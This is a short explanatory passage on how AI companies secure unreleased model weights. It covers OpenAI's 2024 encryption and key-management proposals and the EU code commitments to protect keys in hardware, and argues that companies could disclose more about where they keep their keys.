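In 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed six security measures that it said would require research and investment. One was to keep weights encrypted until they reach authenticated GPUs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. OpenAI also said that year that it already used key management services to store credentials and other secrets, and had built separate controls for unreleased weights, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*.

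Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made their firmest public commitments when they signed the EU code, agreeing to encrypt unreleased weights and protect the keys in hardware, or to do something equally effective. But neither the code nor the companies' statements above show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keeps the keys to its weights in a separate account, a dedicated HSM or an external key store.

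Companies have a reason to disclose little about their weight security, and RAND tells them at level 4 to treat the details as sensitive. But an attacker would gain little from learning that a company keeps its keys in a separate account and requires two people to approve every policy change. Companies have better reason to hide the names of the people who manage the keys, since those people are obvious targets.
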